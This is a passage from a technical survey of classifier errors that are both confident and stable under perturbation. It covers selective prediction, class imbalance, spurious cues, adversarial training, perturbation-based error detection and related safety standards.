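The curve shows that the results for A and B could come from one classifier, which weakens the comparison between them. Suppose a strict gate accepts 840 stories, of which 20 are wrong. A more lenient gate accepts those and another 110, of which 60 are wrong. Its total is 950 stories with 80 errors, the same as B. Loosening the gate quadruples the Type I rate without changing the classifier.

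Using the same confidence threshold for both classifiers doesn't rule this out, because their logits may differ in scale.

Rabanser and Papernot provide a way to allow for coverage. Let a be the classifier's accuracy and c its coverage. The best possible accuracy on accepted inputs is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

B accepts 950 predictions but gets only 900 right in total, so even a perfect gate would let through at least 50 errors. The lowest possible residual error rate at that coverage is 5.3%, and B's rate is 3.2 percentage points above it. A accepts fewer predictions than it gets right, so its lowest possible rate is zero, and its actual rate is 2.4 points above that. Subtracting these minimums reduces the gap between A and B from six points to less than one.

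Rabanser and Papernot show that a classifier can fall short of the best possible accuracy for several reasons. Some inputs are ambiguous, the classifier may be too weak for the task, and the data it is used on may differ from the data it learned from. The score can also put predictions in the wrong order, with confident errors ranked above correct predictions made with less confidence. Calibration often leaves this order nearly unchanged, so it does little to reduce the shortfall.

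A fair comparison fixes either coverage or risk and compares the other. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* fixes risk. The user sets a maximum risk, and the method looks for the highest-coverage gate that keeps risk within that limit with a chosen probability. In the network experiment, the random forest had lower risk and higher coverage than XGBoost, so it does better on either basis.

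### Does accuracy already predict the difference?

Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that many had a confidence score that worked poorly for selective prediction. Reaching an error rate of 2% meant reducing coverage to 61.9% for one network and to 36.2% for another. The error rate of a third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never fell below 5% at any coverage, and at low coverage it rose as the confidence threshold became stricter.

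They fixed the score without retraining the network or changing any prediction. The method subtracts the average logit from each logit and divides the results by a measure of their overall size. The new score is the largest of the resulting values. If the measure of size is the square root of the sum of squares, the football story's logits of 6.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 give a score of 0.84. Doubling all four logits raises the softmax confidence from 97% to 99.96% but leaves the new score at 0.84, so large logits alone can no longer make an error look more certain.

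After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. Accuracy then almost entirely determined how well selective prediction worked across the 84 classifiers, even when the test images differed from the training images. At most one labelled example per class was enough to tune the method.

If this holds for other classifiers, a large difference in Type I rates between two equally accurate models often comes from a fault in the confidence score that a developer can easily fix. The rate would still help reveal the fault, and an operator who relies on the score is exposed to the errors until the developer fixes it. However, Cattelan and Silva's finding concerns the area under the whole curve, and two curves with the same area can differ at the one point an operator uses.

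The repair also doesn't work for two-class problems such as detecting network attacks. Subtracting the average from two logits leaves two values of equal size and opposite sign, so dividing by their size gives every input the same score. The gap between the random forest and XGBoost therefore needs a different repair.

### Is the stability condition worth having?

The rate of high-confidence errors is easier to measure than the Type I rate because it needs no perturbed copies. It is also the right measure for an operator who checks only confidence. In the earlier worked example, that operator would publish all 50 confident errors. The Type I rate of 3.0% describes the risk only for an operator who also perturbs every new story.

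Even then, the stability check has to do better than a stricter confidence threshold. In that example, it reduced accepted errors from 50 to 30 but also coverage from 89% to 78%. Raising the confidence threshold until only 780 stories remained might have left fewer than 30 errors, in which case the 20 extra predictions per story would have been wasted. A study that reports Type I errors should therefore include a comparison with a confidence-only gate at the same coverage.

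Kwon considers "confident chaos", where a model is highly confident but often changes its answers, the worst sign in a model as a whole, and singles out Type I errors as particularly dangerous among individual cases. The two judgements are compatible. A model that is confident but unstable is dangerous if nobody runs the perturbation test. If an operator runs the test and defers the unstable predictions, the problem becomes the number of inputs a person has to review, and the errors that still get through are Type I errors.

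### What rules and standards ask for

Aviation guidance comes closest to requiring something like a Type I rate. Under ARP-4754, guidelines for developing civil aircraft, safety engineers set a maximum failure probability for each subsystem, and the designers have to meet it. For failures that must be extremely improbable, Katz and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per hour of operation.

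A Type I rate counts errors per input, so it can't be compared with this limit directly. If a classifier makes one prediction a second and any undetected error causes the failure, the rate must be below about 3 in 10 trillion. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need roughly 10 trillion independent inputs without a Type I error. In practice, the rest of the aircraft would have to prevent most classifier errors from causing a failure. DO-178, the usual set of guidelines for certifying aircraft software, doesn't apply in its conventional form to neural networks. Katz and colleagues found early proposals for certifying networks at the less critical levels, but none for the level that covers failures that could kill people.

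The European Union's 2024 AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. The instructions for use must state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A provider could report a residual error rate with its coverage under these rules, but doesn't have to.

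These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. Type I errors resemble the unknown scenarios because they give no warning on the road, but they can still be known hazards, since the standard defines "unknown" by what the developers know. Once a labelled test has shown that a classifier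 confidently and stably mistakes a certain kind of obstacle for open road, that scenario is a known hazard, even though the classifier's output still looks normal each time.

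## Why do classifiers make errors that survive perturbation?

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same label. If an input lies near the edge of its region, a small perturbation can push it across and flip the label. A Type I error lies deep inside the region of a wrong class, so the perturbations in the test don't push it across the edge. How deep it must lie depends on how far the perturbations move the logits, as the flip inequality implies.

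This explains why a Type I error is stable, but not how an input like the football story ended up so far inside the wrong region. Some apparent Type I errors are correct predictions on mislabelled inputs. The real errors have several known causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

### Classes that are rare in training

Kalita and Singh found a large group of stable errors on OCTMNIST, the set of retinal scans. Each scan shows abnormal blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, drusen (small deposits under the retina) or a normal retina. For one classifier, they froze ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and trained only a new final layer on the scans. The classifier was right on 62.9% of the 1,000 test scans, but its mean label stability was 0.913.

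These two totals are enough to show that its wrong predictions were mostly stable:

1. The two-degree rotation left every scan unchanged, so one copy in six always kept its label. The other five perturbations kept the label on (6 × 0.913 − 1) / 5, or 89.6%, of their copies and flipped 10.4%.
2. The classifier got 37.1% of the scans wrong. Suppose that every flip happened on one of these scans. Then 10.4 / 37.1, or 28%, of their copies flipped.
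3. The wrong predictions therefore kept their label on at least about 72% of the copies from the five working perturbations.

If the flips were spread evenly over right and wrong predictions, the figure would be 90%. The actual figure is probably between 72% and 90%, because wrong predictions on these scans were somewhat less stable than correct ones. At 72%, wrong predictions would have flipped an average of 1.4 times each, so every one of them could have flipped at least once.

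Kalita and Singh subtract each classifier's mean consistency score from its accuracy. For the frozen ResNet-18, this gives 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. A large negative difference means many predictions are wrong but stable. The difference mostly reflects the error rate, because all their classifiers had high consistency scores.

The frozen network might have caused the errors, since features learned from photographs may suit retinal scans poorly. They tested this by training ResNet-18 in other ways. Fine-tuning starts from the ImageNet weights and adjusts all of them, while training from scratch uses only the scans. The validation scans in the last column have the same mix of classes as the training data.

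| Training of ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap on test scans | Gap on validation scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, 5 passes through the data | 62.9% | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| Final layer, up to 30 passes | 62.2% | 0.917 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.2% | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| From scratch | 75.3% | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |

Unsuitable features can't be the whole explanation for the gap on the test scans. Fine-tuning and training from scratch both reduced the gap, but neither removed it. About a fifth of the improvement from fine-tuning came from a lower consistency score, not from better accuracy. The network trained from scratch had never seen a photograph, yet when it was 62% accurate during training, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than that of a frozen network with the same accuracy.

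The last column suggests that the mix of classes in the training data is a cause of these errors. Of the training scans, 47.2% were normal, 34.4% showed abnormal vessels, 10.5% showed swelling and 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers of each. A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like, so its logit for a class is roughly the evidence in the image plus the logarithm of the class's share of the training data. This adds ln(0.472 / 0.080), or about 1.77 points, to the logit for "normal" relative to "drusen", and perturbing the scan doesn't change that amount. If the evidence is evenly balanced between the two classes, the classifier predicts "normal", and a perturbation has to move the logits by about 1.3 to change the prediction.

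The frozen ResNet-18 recognized just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on the rest were as stable as its other predictions. To correct for the class mix, Kalita and Singh adjusted each logit:

corrected logit = logit + ln(share in test set) − ln(share in training set)

Drusen gains 1.14 points and normal loses 0.64. Averaged over 33 runs with several networks and training methods, the gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. Average recall for drusen, the share of drusen scans that the classifiers recognized, rose from 14% to 53%.

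That correction used the true class mix of the test set, which an operator may not know. When Kalita and Singh estimated the mix from unlabelled scans, the gap shrank only to −0.224. They don't explain the gap that remains after the full correction. Frozen networks had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 even on the validation scans, so something other than the class mix must also produce stable errors. The scans are only 28 pixels wide and may lack the detail needed to distinguish some conditions, but they didn't test this.

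Kalita and Singh tested the class mix directly by creating the same imbalance in CIFAR-10. They removed most of the bird and cat photographs from the training data and kept the test set balanced.

| Bird and cat training images kept | Recall for birds and cats | Their label stability | Gap, all classes | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
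| 2% | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

When trained with 2% of the images, the classifier got 91% of the birds and cats wrong, but its predicted label changed on only 18% of their perturbed copies. Even if all those changes happened on wrong predictions, the wrong predictions kept their label on at least 80% of copies. Using fewer images changed both the class mix and how much the classifier could learn about what a bird looks like. But correcting for the class mix removed about 80% of the added gap, even though the correction teaches the classifier nothing new about birds.

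This is the easiest cause to check for and to treat. Developers can measure recall for each class and, if they know the class mix in use, adjust the logits without retraining. Adjusting for the wrong mix creates new errors. For example, a classifier adjusted for equal classes would give many false drusen warnings in a clinic where nearly every patient is healthy.

### Misleading cues

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies a class in the training data without defining it. If nearly every training story that names a football club is labeled Sports, a classifier can do well by relying on club names. A story about a club's share sale is then mislabeled Sports, and a typo in "shares" doesn't change the prediction because the club's name is still there.

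Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, planted cues of this kind in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version, they added a single pixel at the left edge whose position revealed the digit. In another, they gave each digit its own type of background texture. A ResNet learned both training sets without error. When they removed the pixel, the ResNet got 73.8% of the digits wrong, although the digits were as clear as before. When they assigned the textures at random, it got 87.8% wrong. A network that used only texture would get about 90% wrong, since one image in ten would receive its usual texture by chance, so the ResNet had learned almost nothing else.

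Jacobsen and colleagues didn't measure how confident or stable these errors were. But a background texture would survive a slight blur or a change in brightness, so the classifier would probably still make many of these errors in a perturbation test.

Misleading cues can occur in a dataset without anyone planting them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, although it should be of little use for recognizing handwritten 8s in general. Most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). Changing each by as much as 0.4 leaves nearly all of them on the same side of 0.5, so the number of bright pixels hardly changes.

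Cues can also make confidence misleading. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that in groups where a classifier does badly, its confidence can be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 100 stories about club finances right, and its confidence is above 90% for 50 of its 60 errors but only 10 of its correct predictions. Keeping only the predictions above 90% lowers its accuracy on these stories from 40% to 17%. Accuracy over all stories may still rise, which hides the problem.

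In a survey of the field, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes one remedy, group distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, whereas this method minimizes the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. It works only for groups the developer has thought to define. Developers can also break the link between the cue and the label in the training data, for example by adding business stories that name clubs. A tester who suspects a cue can perturb it directly. If replacing the club's name with a bank's changes the label to Business, the error is no longer stable under the new test.

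### Features the classifier ignores

A classifier that relies on club names may pay no attention to the word "shares". Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when a change to the input alters its true class. To show how far it can go, they built a network that can run backwards:

1. The network turns each image into a set of logits and a remainder, which the classification doesn't use.
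2. They took the logits from one image and the remainder from another.
3. They ran the network backwards on the combination to produce a new image.

The new image looked like the second one but had exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the picture changed into something else. The network was about as accurate as standard networks at the time, with an error rate of 29.5%. A search also found similar images that fool an ordinary ResNet.

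One explanation is the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving the right class a high probability. Once a few features are enough to do that on the training data, the network gains little by learning more. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) found that a classifier that uses no irrelevant features but misses some necessary ones is robust to small changes, even though it can't be accurate.

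To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues add a second classifier, trained to predict the digit from the remainder, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. This forces information about the class into the logits. With this training, the reversible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% on the images without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% on those with random textures. (The larger improvements they report, about 38 and 28 percentage points, are relative to the ResNet.) The method only partly solves the problem, and it requires a reversible network.

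More recent work found the same weakness in standard image networks. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) starts from one image and moves towards a very different one in small steps, choosing each step so that confidence in the original class hardly changes. It found continuous paths between images no person would confuse, along which confidence stayed high. If a class's region extends that far, many unrelated images lie deep inside it.

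### Inputs unlike the training data

Training data fix a classifier's answers only near the training inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks becomes extremely confident at a great distance. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. As a result, they cut the input space into a finite number of pieces, and within each piece every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The argument then runs as follows:

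1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. Because the number of pieces is finite, t × x eventually stays in one piece.
2. In that piece, the logit of class k is t × v(k) + a(k), where v(k) and a(k) are fixed numbers.
3. The class with the largest v(k) pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to t.
4. The softmax confidence in that class therefore approaches 100%.

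This holds for almost every x, under a mild condition on the network's weights. If the lead grows by half a point each time t increases by 1, a two-class classifier is about 99% confident at t = 10, when the lead has grown by 5 points. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because after dividing the logits by 2, the classifier still reaches the same confidence when t is about twice as large.

The argument also implies that the prediction is stable. A perturbation of fixed size can change a ReLU network's logits by only a limited amount, however large t is, but the margin keeps growing as t increases. So beyond some distance, no perturbation of that size can flip the label.

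Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. It is more relevant to tables of measurements, where a sensor fault or a wrong unit can produce a number a thousand times too large.

However, a later paper, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), found a different pattern across eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the predicted probabilities tended to drift towards each class's share of that data. With ten equally common classes, that means 10% for each. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants increasingly determined the output. This tendency has exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

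With balanced classes, this drift lowers confidence, so a confidence threshold would catch many of the errors. When one class dominates, however, the drift can produce confident errors. If 99% of the payments used to train a fraud detector were legitimate, the drift would move its output for an unusual payment towards 99% confidence in "legitimate", and small changes to the payment would not alter that.

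Both patterns have remedies. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. Training on the noise images alone left the network highly confident on similar images, so they also searched around each noise image for the most confident prediction and reduced its confidence. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, with little effect on accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that, far from the data, this class scores higher than all the original ones.

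Kang and colleagues use the drift instead. They trained networks to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing at random earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As an input becomes unfamiliar, the predicted rewards drift towards −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstains.

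### Can training for stability lock in wrong answers?

Developers often train classifiers to be stable. In adversarial training, the standard method, they look for the small change to each training input that most misleads the classifier, then train on the changed input with its original label. This pushes predictions on the training inputs towards the right answer, but it also makes the classifier more stable on new inputs, including those it gets wrong.

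In the earlier worked example, 30 of the news classifier's 50 confident errors were stable and 20 flipped. If training for stability removed every flip but changed no prediction or confidence on the original stories, accuracy would stay at 92%. But the Type I rate would rise from 3.0% to 5.0%, and the residual error rate from 3.8% to 5.6% (50 of 890).

Merkli, Bielik and colleagues, in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, report that training for robustness often leaves a classifier both robust and wrong on many inputs, which gives a false sense of safety. In a related test, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, then checked whether classifiers did too. When no pixel changed by more than 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new label for 51% of the successfully altered images, and one designed for robustness did so for 8%. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting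 Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that robust classifiers are worse than ordinary ones at recognizing such changes.

A mathematical proof guarantees that another classifier keeps the right label on at least 87% of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it assumes that such changes never change which digit an image shows. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of 100 images that a program had altered, but on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, which is about chance.

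It is hard to choose how much change a classifier should tolerate. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, next to one with barely visible random noise. By a common measure, the two changes are the same size. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. They also prove that finding a measure of distance that always matches people's judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

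Training for stability can also favour a misleading cue over the feature that defines the class. Here is a simplified version of an example from the same paper:

- The true feature is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and it is always right.
- The cue is +1 or −1. It matches the class in 95.5% of the dataset, but in only 50.5% of cases outside it.
- Noise can change each number by up to 0.99.

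The noise can reverse the sign of the true feature but not the sign of the cue. A classifier trained to withstand the noise will therefore use the cue, and it will score 95.5% on the dataset with or without noise. Outside the dataset, 49.5% of its predictions will be wrong, and no permitted noise will flip any of them.

Several methods try to limit the harm adversarial training does. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often, though those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* finds that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far away in some directions, and adds deliberately mislabeled training examples to counter this. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable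 by (Proper) Definition* changes the training objective so that the output no longer has to stay constant around each input.

Stability training can also make image classifiers less confident when they are wrong, which would put some of the newly stable errors below the confidence threshold. Training could therefore raise or lower the Type I rate, so a developer should measure the rate before and after.

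Merkli and colleagues address the problem most directly. Their method rewards stability where the classifier is right and penalizes it where the classifier is wrong, so that the classifier can abstain when a prediction is unstable. They then combine this classifier with another model. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, the combination raised the share of images classified both correctly and robustly from 26.2% to 87.8%, and ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%.

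## Can perturbation tests flag these errors when the right answer is unknown?

A perturbation test can't pick out Type I errors, because a wrong prediction only counts as a Type I error if it passes the test, and correct predictions can pass too. In the earlier worked example, predictions for 780 of 1,000 stories were confident and never flipped, and 30 of those were wrong. The operator can use the test to identify the 780, but can't tell which 30 are wrong.

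Nobody can count the errors without labels either. The classifier could give the same outputs on a second set of 1,000 stories and their copies, but with an editor agreeing with it on all 780 stories that pass. That set would contain no Type I errors, while the first contains 30. A procedure that uses only the outputs would give the same count for both sets, so at least one count would be wrong.

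Extra assumptions make a rough estimate possible. Kalita and Singh tried a method that sets a confidence threshold on labelled images so that the share of predictions above it equals the accuracy. The share above the same threshold on new, unlabelled images is then the estimate of accuracy on those images. On corrupted photographs, the estimate was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points, or 12.4 points when consistency under perturbation replaced confidence. Even the smaller error is larger than the Type I rate of 3.0% in the worked example.

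A pass does hide some detail, though. Two stories can keep their labels on all 20 copies while the classifier's confidence drops from 97% to 91% on one and doesn't change on the other. One might also need a much larger perturbation than the other before its label changes. If right and wrong predictions tend to differ in these ways, measuring the differences with the same perturbations could help rank the 780 stories by risk.

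### Evidence that finer signals help

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, trained a second network, the detector, to predict when an image classifier is wrong. They made five altered copies of each image: a mirror image, a blurred copy, a greyscale copy, one with higher contrast and one with adjusted brightness levels. The detector received the classifier's highest logits for the original and the logits of the same classes for each copy. They trained it on labelled images that the classifier had not trained on.

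On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right about 72% of the time. The results separate what the copies added from what the detector added:

| Signal | AUROC for telling right from wrong |
|---|---|
| Confidence on the original | 0.807 |
| Change in the probabilities after one transformation, no training | 0.708 to 0.809 |
| Detector, original only | 0.813 |
| Detector, original and one copy | 0.821 to 0.834 |
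| Detector, original and all five copies | 0.846 |

Without a trained detector, the amount a prediction changed under perturbation was no better than confidence at flagging errors. With a trained detector, using the perturbed copies raised the AUROC by 0.033. The gain was 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.009 on ImageNet, where the detector was used to detect errors in the classifier's first choice.

The copies helped more with inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained classifiers on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested them on all ten, so every prediction on the missing two was wrong. Averaged over ten choices of missing classes, the AUROC for detecting errors, including these, was 0.715 using confidence, 0.716 using the detector without copies and 0.762 using the detector with copies.

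Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, measured how large a change it takes to flip a prediction. Their robust radius is the smallest limit on the change to each pixel that still allows the label to change. Finding it exactly is impractical for large networks, so they estimate it:

1. Calculate how each pixel should change to make the predicted class less likely. This gives a direction in which to push the image.
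2. Push the image in that direction and check whether the label changes.
3. Repeat with larger or smaller steps until the smallest successful step is clear.

A faster version skips the repeated checks. It divides the predicted class's lead over each rival by the rate at which that lead shrinks along the chosen direction, and takes the smallest result. If Sports leads Business by 4 points and the lead shrinks by 2 points per unit, the estimated distance is 2 units. This version processed 825 images per second, against 952 for confidence alone, so it needs far less computation than running six perturbed copies.

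Wrong predictions lay closer to the boundary than correct ones. For one network with ordinary training, the median radius for correct predictions was more than five times that for wrong ones.

Yan and Weng then widened this difference with Radius Aware Training (RAT). When the network classifies a training image correctly, RAT works like ordinary adversarial training, which moves the boundary away from the image. When the network is wrong, RAT alters the image to make it easier, which reduces the pressure to move the error deep into the correct region or far from the boundary. The table compares confidence with the radius from the repeated search on the same kind of network.

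| Dataset, network and training | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, ordinary | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, RAT | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110, RAT | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, RAT | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110, RAT | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, RAT | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The radius is a better signal than ordinary confidence on CIFAR-10, slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and clearly worse on ImageNet. Yan and Weng claim that their method beats all other confidence scores on every dataset, but on ImageNet it does so only when they combine the new training with ordinary confidence. Their evidence for the training method, RAT, is also less clear than it looks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with the radius reached 0.955 and RAT reached 0.959, a difference within the variation between repeated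 runs.

To flag Type I errors, a score must separate right from wrong among confident predictions. As Yan and Weng raised the confidence threshold, every score became worse at this, but the radius declined less than the others. They didn't first remove predictions that flip under mild perturbations, so the result covers high-confidence errors in general, not just Type I errors.

### Evidence that they mostly repeat confidence

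Kalita and Singh tested whether perturbed copies of an image provide information that confidence alone doesn't, using 201 evaluations across five groups of image classifiers. The consistency score in the table combines label stability with confidence deviation.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
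| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

All comparisons use AUROC for distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the first group, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of confidence (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). In the other four groups, it was higher than that of confidence in 9 of 153 evaluations. Kalita and Singh tried several other ways to measure the change in confidence and to weight the two parts of the score, but none raised its AUROC to that of confidence.

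The result for confident predictions is the most relevant to Type I errors. In the first group, about 600 predictions per run had a confidence of 90% or more, and about 15 of these were wrong. Label stability separated the wrong predictions from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.508, about chance level, compared with 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin.

An AUROC that close to 0.5 has a concrete meaning. If a check only records whether a prediction flipped, its AUROC is

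½ + ½ × (share of wrong predictions that flip − share of right predictions that flip)

An AUROC of 0.508 therefore means that confident errors flipped only about 1.6 percentage points more often than confident correct predictions. In the worked example, which used invented figures, 40% of confident errors and 11% of confident correct predictions flipped, giving a much higher AUROC of 0.65. With Kalita and Singh's classifiers, an operator who held back every confident prediction that flipped would hardly have changed the error rate among the rest.

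Stronger perturbations don't help. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six perturbations in five steps. The consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755, presumably because stronger perturbations also flip many correct predictions.

### The redundancy condition

Kalita and Singh explain these results by considering all inputs for which a classifier produces the same logits, some of which it classifies correctly and some incorrectly.

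1. Label stability and confidence deviation depend on two things only: the logits for the original and the amounts by which each perturbation changes them.
2. Suppose that, among inputs with the same original logits, the changes follow the same distribution whether the prediction is right or wrong.
3. Label stability and confidence deviation then follow the same distribution for right and wrong predictions too.
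4. Observing them therefore doesn't alter the probability that the prediction is right, given the logits.
5. The best possible score ranks predictions by that probability. Since the copies leave it unchanged, no score that uses them can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the original logits.

Step 2, the redundancy condition, is an empirical claim. Kalita and Singh tested it in 84 evaluations. They sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Perturbations moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by about the same amount, so the margin largely determined which ones flipped.

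The test has two limitations. It covers only groups with at least five right and five wrong predictions. If 600 confident images contain just 15 errors, most of the high-margin groups, where Type I errors would be, probably had too few errors to qualify. The test also measures the size of the logit change but not its direction, so a change that lowers the Sports logit and raises the Business logit can be the same size as one that leaves the gap between them unchanged.

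Step 5 also concerns the best score that can be computed from the original logits, which may not be softmax confidence. Even when the condition holds, a score that uses the copies could beat softmax confidence by making up for confidence's poor use of the logits.

### When the copies do add information

The condition fails when something has distorted the original output. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. Under the four kinds of random noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most useful perturbation, and a score based on it alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. Attacked inputs are a similar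 case.

The benefit is hard to use in practice because an operator would need labelled examples of much the same disturbance beforehand. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence and fitted the combination on labelled images with the same corruption, noise included, the AUROC under noise rose by 0.13. Fitting it on clean images raised the AUROC by only 0.009. Fitting it on other kinds of noise raised it by 0.067, but fitting it on blur, weather and digital corruptions barely raised it at all.

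The other exception is to average the classifier's probabilities over the copies and use the highest average as the confidence, instead of measuring how much the copies disagree. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. Among the thirteen varied networks, it left the AUROC at 0.865. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the probability that the original logits already imply. Another possibility is that right and wrong predictions respond differently to mirroring and shifting, in which case the redundancy condition fails for those changes.

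### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of perturbation. Mild changes such as brightness or blur push an image in directions that have little to do with the nearest decision boundary. Yan and Weng push it in a direction chosen to make the predicted class lose, so their radius depends on both the predicted class's lead and how quickly that lead can shrink. Confidence doesn't measure how quickly the lead can shrink, and neither does Kalita and Singh's result about mild changes.

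Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, provide a better test of whether worst-case distance adds information beyond confidence, because they compare predictions with similar confidence. Using only the predicted labels, they search for a small change to each image that flips its label. They then fit a curve for the typical size of this change at each level of confidence. An image's adversarial distance is the size of its own change minus the typical size, so a low value means that the prediction flips unusually easily for its confidence.

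One experiment used a classifier trained on images of cats and dogs, with black cats removed from the training data. Among the images it labelled "cat", the 20 with the lowest adversarial distance included about four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied. A random selection had about as many errors as implied. Confidence was similar in both groups, so selecting by distance must account for the extra errors.

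Worst-case distance still can't explain all the results, since it performed worse than confidence on ImageNet. The successes come from tasks with two or ten classes and the failures from tasks with 100 or 1,000. That pattern is based on few datasets, and its cause is unclear.

The quality of the original confidence scores probably matters too. Many of Kalita and Singh's frozen networks were well calibrated, and their confidence already ranked predictions well. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also gave their detector all the main logits from every copy, including the direction of each change, whereas Kalita and Singh mostly tested summaries. None of the studies ran both kinds of perturbation on the same classifier. They also didn't report how well the radius separates right from wrong among confident predictions that have already passed a mild perturbation test, which an operator worried about Type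 I errors would need to know.

### A guarantee of stability

If large margins prevent flips, an operator can certify some predictions as stable without perturbing them at all. Kalita and Singh derive such a rule from the inequality between margin and logit change:

1. Collect unlabelled images like those the classifier will see in use.
2. Perturb each one and calculate R, which is √2 times its largest logit change.
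3. Choose a level β, such as 5%, and find a threshold q that about 95% of the R values don't exceed. With 1,000 images, q is the 951st smallest.
4. Certify a new prediction if its margin is greater than q.

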